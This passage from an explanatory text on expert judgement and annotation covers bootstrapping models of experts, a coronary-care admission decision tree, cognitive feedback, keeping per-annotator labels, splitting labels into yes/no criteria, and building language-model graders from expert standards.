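If experts all overlook the same cue, combining their judgements produces stable labels that are wrong for the same kind of case. Measuring repeat agreement won't reveal these errors. The organisation has to compare the labels with outcomes and check whether the errors are concentrated in cases where the overlooked cue has a warning value.

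### Replacing an expert with a model of that expert

An analyst can fit a weighted sum of cues to an expert's past judgements, then use it to judge new cases in the expert's place. Researchers call this bootstrapping. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported that such models nearly always predicted outcomes better than the people they were based on.

The lens model equation shows why this can work. The model has perfect consistency, so its accuracy is matching times predictability, $G R_e$. Its advantage over the expert is

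$$G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

The first part is the accuracy the expert loses through inconsistency ($R_s$ below 1). The second is the accuracy the expert gains from knowledge the model leaves out ($C$).

The averages from Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis give a rough idea of how much more accurate models of people's judgments are than the people themselves. Across all tasks, people's accuracy was 0.55, and models of them would have scored about 0.64. For experts, the figures were 0.49 and 0.50. Experts were more consistent than novices and had more knowledge that the models missed, so replacing them with models would have improved accuracy very little on average.

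A model of an expert also keeps the expert's choice of cues. If a loan officer distrusts every firm that has changed accountant, even though changing accountant is unrelated to default, the model will penalise all such firms. If the bank knows which firms defaulted, it is usually better to fit the weights to those outcomes, unless it has outcomes only for firms its officers approved.

The bank can look for cues the model is missing by letting officers overrule it and recording their reasons. If the officers usually turn out to be right, the model lacks something they know, such as an owner's conviction for fraud. If they are usually wrong, overruling the model is bringing back the inconsistency the model was meant to remove.

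### The coronary-care tree

A short decision tree specifies which cues to check and in what order, so everyone who follows it correctly gives a case the same label. The best-known example concerns patients with chest pain. Hagen (1997) notes in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* that over half of those admitted to US hospitals did not have acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

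Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, studied a 100-bed rural hospital where doctors in training chose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. They tested the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a card that gives the probability of ischaemia from seven yes/no findings. For a year, they gave doctors the card only in alternate weeks. Doctors sent 57% of patients to coronary care in the weeks with cards and 53% in the weeks without. The cards made no clear difference, but the doctors' decisions had already changed before the trial began.

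| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% | 22% |
| January to June 1988, after a talk about the instrument | 50 | 56% | 24% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, the trial | 89 | 54% | 17% |
| July to December 1989 | 45 | 64% | 18% |

In interviews, the doctors could remember the findings on the card but not the probabilities. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had taught them which cues to look at. To show that a doctor could then do well without calculating anything, they proposed a rule with three questions:

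1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, one part of the heartbeat's trace? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other finding on the card, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise an ordinary bed.

Green and Mehr plotted how many heart attacks the tree caught against how many other patients it sent to coronary care. The tree did about as well as the instrument, the doctors after the talk, and a simple tally that assigned patients to coronary care if they had more than two of the findings.

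They gave no figures for the tree, but the doctors' results show roughly what "as well" means. During the trial, the doctors sent 13 of 15 heart-attack patients straight to coronary care and kept out about half of the other patients. In 1984 and 1985 they had kept out at most 13% of patients without a heart attack. Because the trial included only 15 heart-attack patients, the doctors' true rate of sending such patients straight to coronary care could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98%.

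Later accounts make stronger claims. Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, call the tree more accurate than both the instrument and the doctors' intuition, but they compare it with the doctors' decisions before the talk. According to *The power of simplicity*, the researchers "developed and implemented" the tree to replace the instrument. Green and Mehr's paper reports no such use. They scored the tree only retrospectively, so their results can't show whether doctors would follow it.

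The tree also depended on a much larger analysis. The instrument's developers had chosen its seven findings from 57 candidates as the best predictors of ischaemia. Someone without that analysis could easily write a tree that is just as short but has the wrong questions.

Organisations with records of outcomes can build their own trees using the free software presented in *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's tests on ten datasets, these trees predicted about as well as regression and random forests (which combine many larger trees).

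The main weakness of a tree is that later cues can't correct an early answer. For example, a patient may have had a heart attack, take nitroglycerin for chest pain, have abnormal T waves and report some chest pain, but have no ST change and have come in mainly for another complaint. The instrument gives this patient a 47% probability of ischaemia, yet the tree assigns an ordinary bed. The tree sends a patient whose only finding is a raised or lowered ST segment to coronary care, although the probability is 17%. The ST change may deserve priority for other reasons, but a hospital should decide this deliberately.

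The hospital should look for such failures by reviewing the patients who had a heart attack after the tree had assigned them an ordinary bed. If many of them shared a cue that the tree doesn't use, the tree needs another question. Finding such a pattern takes many patients. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* describes a rule that doctors did use. The share of patients without major complications whom they sent to less intensive units rose from 21% to 36%. With the rule, 33 of the 35 patients who had complications went to coronary care or a monitored unit, compared with eight of nine before. Nine patients are far too few to show that the rule was as safe as the doctors' earlier decisions.

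### Feedback about the cues

Experts may not need a rule if they can learn which cues to trust. In cognitive feedback, they receive information about how cues relate to outcomes, how they weigh the cues themselves, or both. A 1989 review by William Balzer and colleagues found that the first kind of information improved judgements but the second did not. This makes sense, since an officer who learns that a firm's age carries 40% of the weight in her judgements still doesn't know whether it should carry 10% or 60%.

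The talk at the rural hospital was the useful kind of feedback, but it may not have caused the whole change. More than two years passed between the first two periods, and new doctors had arrived. Senior staff also commented on unnecessary coronary-care admissions at meetings. But private doctors at the same hospital used coronary care about as often as before, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

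Hagen thinks the informal feedback in the months after the talk was important, and cites a review of 50 randomised trials of medical education. Programmes that added practical tools, reminders or feedback improved results more than those that only passed on information. Green and Mehr mention a trial in which doctors received probabilities without personal contact and didn't change their decisions. Gaeth and Shanteau's soil judges likewise gained little from a lecture but improved with interactive practice.

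To check whether feedback has worked, the analyst should collect new labels a few months later and estimate the weights again. If the weights haven't changed, the experts didn't use the feedback. If the weights have moved towards the recommended ones but accuracy hasn't improved, the recommended weights may be wrong, or the experts may have become less consistent while trying to use unfamiliar cues. The analyst can distinguish between these two explanations by having the experts label some cases twice.

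### Keeping each expert's labels

People who build datasets for AI systems often keep only the majority label for each case. The three invented loan officers show how this can hide differences between experts. Ines adds up points for six warning signs, Karl counts the signs, and Ruth checks at most three. The three disagree about 16 of the 64 possible firms, yet the majority label matches Ines's label for every firm. An analyst with only the majority labels would find Ines's policy and no evidence of the other two, and an AI system trained on those labels would learn to imitate her.

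With each officer's labels, the analyst could still calculate the majority label and could also estimate the three officers' policies separately. Separate estimates are useful because annotators can differ in stable ways, but the analyst needs repeated cases to tell a different policy from an occasional mistake.

### Splitting one label into criteria

Even complete records of who chose which label may not explain a disagreement. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) asked procurement experts to classify sentences from commercial documents by how each sentence might persuade a company to buy something. The four categories were performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, and no persuasive value. The experts often disagreed, so they broke the three persuasive categories into nine yes/no criteria, three for each. One criterion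 is whether the sentence mentions a financial gain, and another is whether it refers to preventing a risk.

The researchers had five language models apply each criterion separately to 4,699 sentences. They looked for two faults that need different remedies.

Annotators can't apply an unstable criterion consistently. When at least one model answered yes to the criterion about mandatory requirements, the models split three to two 38% of the time and all answered yes only 20% of the time. For perceived quality, the figures were 23% and 45%. "Mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or for something to work, so the criterion needs a clearer definition.

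Overlapping criteria cause disagreement even when each one is clear. For example, a sentence that promises a faster and more intuitive product fits both "performance" and "user experience". Of the sentences that met at least one criterion, 45% fell into two or more categories. Rewording the criteria won't fix this, so the dataset's designers must allow several labels per sentence or state which category takes priority.

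Five experts then labelled 500 items with a single category each. Every expert saw 62 sentences twice and gave the same category about 71 to 90% of the time. Agreement between experts, corrected for chance, was about 0.28. If the experts used the four categories equally often, their agreement with themselves, corrected the same way, would be 0.61 to 0.87. That is well above 0.28, so much of the disagreement between experts probably came from stable differences in how they read the sentences or the categories.

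The experts didn't answer the nine criteria in this test, so the results can't show whether splitting the label makes people more consistent. The results do offer some support for using the models to find problems. The experts disagreed most often about performance versus user experience, which was also where the models found the most overlap. But there were only three boundaries between categories, and the other two ranked in opposite orders for disagreement and overlap.

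The bank could split "risky" in much the same way:

1. Write yes/no questions that an officer can answer from the file, such as "Can the firm cover next year's repayments from its income?"
2. Have several officers answer them for the same firms, with some repeats, and also give an overall label.
3. Rewrite any question on which the officers split or contradict themselves.
4. Where two answers nearly always go together, decide whether both questions are necessary.
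5. Check how well the answers predict each officer's overall label.

The last step can reveal two failures. If an officer's answers always support the overall label, the officer may be choosing the label first and then answering to match. If officers answer every question consistently but their answers predict their overall labels poorly, the officers are using something the questions don't cover.

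### Turning expert reasoning into automated grading

Some developers turn experts' criteria into written standards that a language model can apply. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI systems' answers to questions about the news. The researchers work at or with Forum AI, which develops language-model graders of this kind.

Researchers interviewed senior experts about specific answers and asked which details had influenced their judgement and what would have changed it. They turned recurring points into standards and revised these until other experts could apply them consistently. Two experts then independently labelled a set of examples, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers adjusted an automated grader until it reproduced the agreed labels, then tested it on new examples.

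| Judgement | Agreement between experts (α) | Grader's match with agreed labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality of the answer | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement, corrected for chance, and F1 combines the share of a grader's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Both have a maximum of 1, but they measure different things, so the table doesn't show that the grader is more reliable than the experts.

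Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own graders without the standards. At identifying bad sources, the expert-guided grader had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' graders. The researchers conclude that expert guidance was the critical factor. But the expert-guided grader also had labelled examples and many rounds of adjustment, while the agents' graders had no labels and one round. The experts' own categories also defined what counted as "bad", and the agents had no way of knowing those categories.

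The expert-guided grader classifies most individual sources correctly, but its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores. Ranking AI systems' answers by these scores could therefore produce a misleading order.

Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that settling every disagreement also hides the cases on which good experts differ. They don't know whether another panel would have produced different standards. To test this, a new panel could label the same answers without seeing the standards. If its members agree with one another but not with the grader, the standards reflect the first panel's particular views.

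#### What written criteria miss

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with records of which ones people had accepted, given prizes or voted for. Language models and other software proposed criteria that might explain these choices. The researchers then compared a model that used only scores on the criteria with one that also learned directly from the texts.

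For votes on short stories, the criteria model ranked a preferred story above another 66.5% of the time, and the fuller model 79.2%. Since guessing would give 50%, the criteria captured about 57% of what the fuller model could predict:

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5} \approx 0.57$$

The share was generally at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, though lower for some tasks, and between 61 and 85% in humour, creative writing and academic peer review. Increasing the number of criteria for the stories from eight to 144 didn't close the gap. It raised the criteria model's figure from 60.7 to 66.5%, and the researchers estimated that the figure would level off at 66.8%.

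The gap affected which texts the models selected. When the two models chose different papers as the one reviewers would accept, the fuller model was right about twice as often. For highly cited papers, it was right more than four times as often.

This is good evidence that a list of criteria can leave out something that predicts people's choices, but weaker evidence that the missing part is expertise. Although the researchers removed many misleading clues, such as the time of a post, the fuller model may still have picked up fashions or other influences unrelated to quality. Also, software proposed the criteria, and experienced editors or reviewers might have stated more of their reasons.

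A team that replaces an overall label with criteria should therefore keep collecting the overall label for a random sample of cases. If experts often prefer one case to another that scores just as well on every criterion, the team can show them such pairs and ask what makes the difference. Some answers will become new criteria. If experts can't explain a stable preference, the team should keep their overall labels in the dataset and check those labels against outcomes where possible.
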